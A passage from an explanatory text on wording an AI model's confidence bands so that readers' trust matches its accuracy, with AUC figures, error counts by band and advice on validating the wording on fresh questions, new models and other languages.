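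The revised wording barely changes average trust, which is 85%, but it changes how readers distribute that trust among answers. If everyone gave the estimates in the table, their AUC would be 0.82, compared with 0.5 if they gave every answer the same estimate. The draft wording would also give an AUC of 0.82, because it puts the bands in the same order. Rewording can correct the size of readers' estimates, but better separating correct from incorrect answers within a band requires a better measure of the model's confidence.

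The bands also make checking more efficient. The middle and low bands contain 300 answers and 110 of the 138 errors, so a reader who checks them finds an error in about one of every three. Checking 300 answers at random would find about 41 errors, or one in seven.

The developer should test the final wording on different questions from those used to choose it, and include both right and wrong answers. An accuracy of 40% measured on 100 answers has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so rewriting a sentence to remove the last 3 points of the gap is pointless. The developer should also remeasure the bands for each new model and for subjects where it may be less reliable, and retest the wording in each language. Even then, the high band contains 28 wrong answers that look exactly like the 672 right ones, so a reader for whom an error would be serious still has to check the answers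 in that band.
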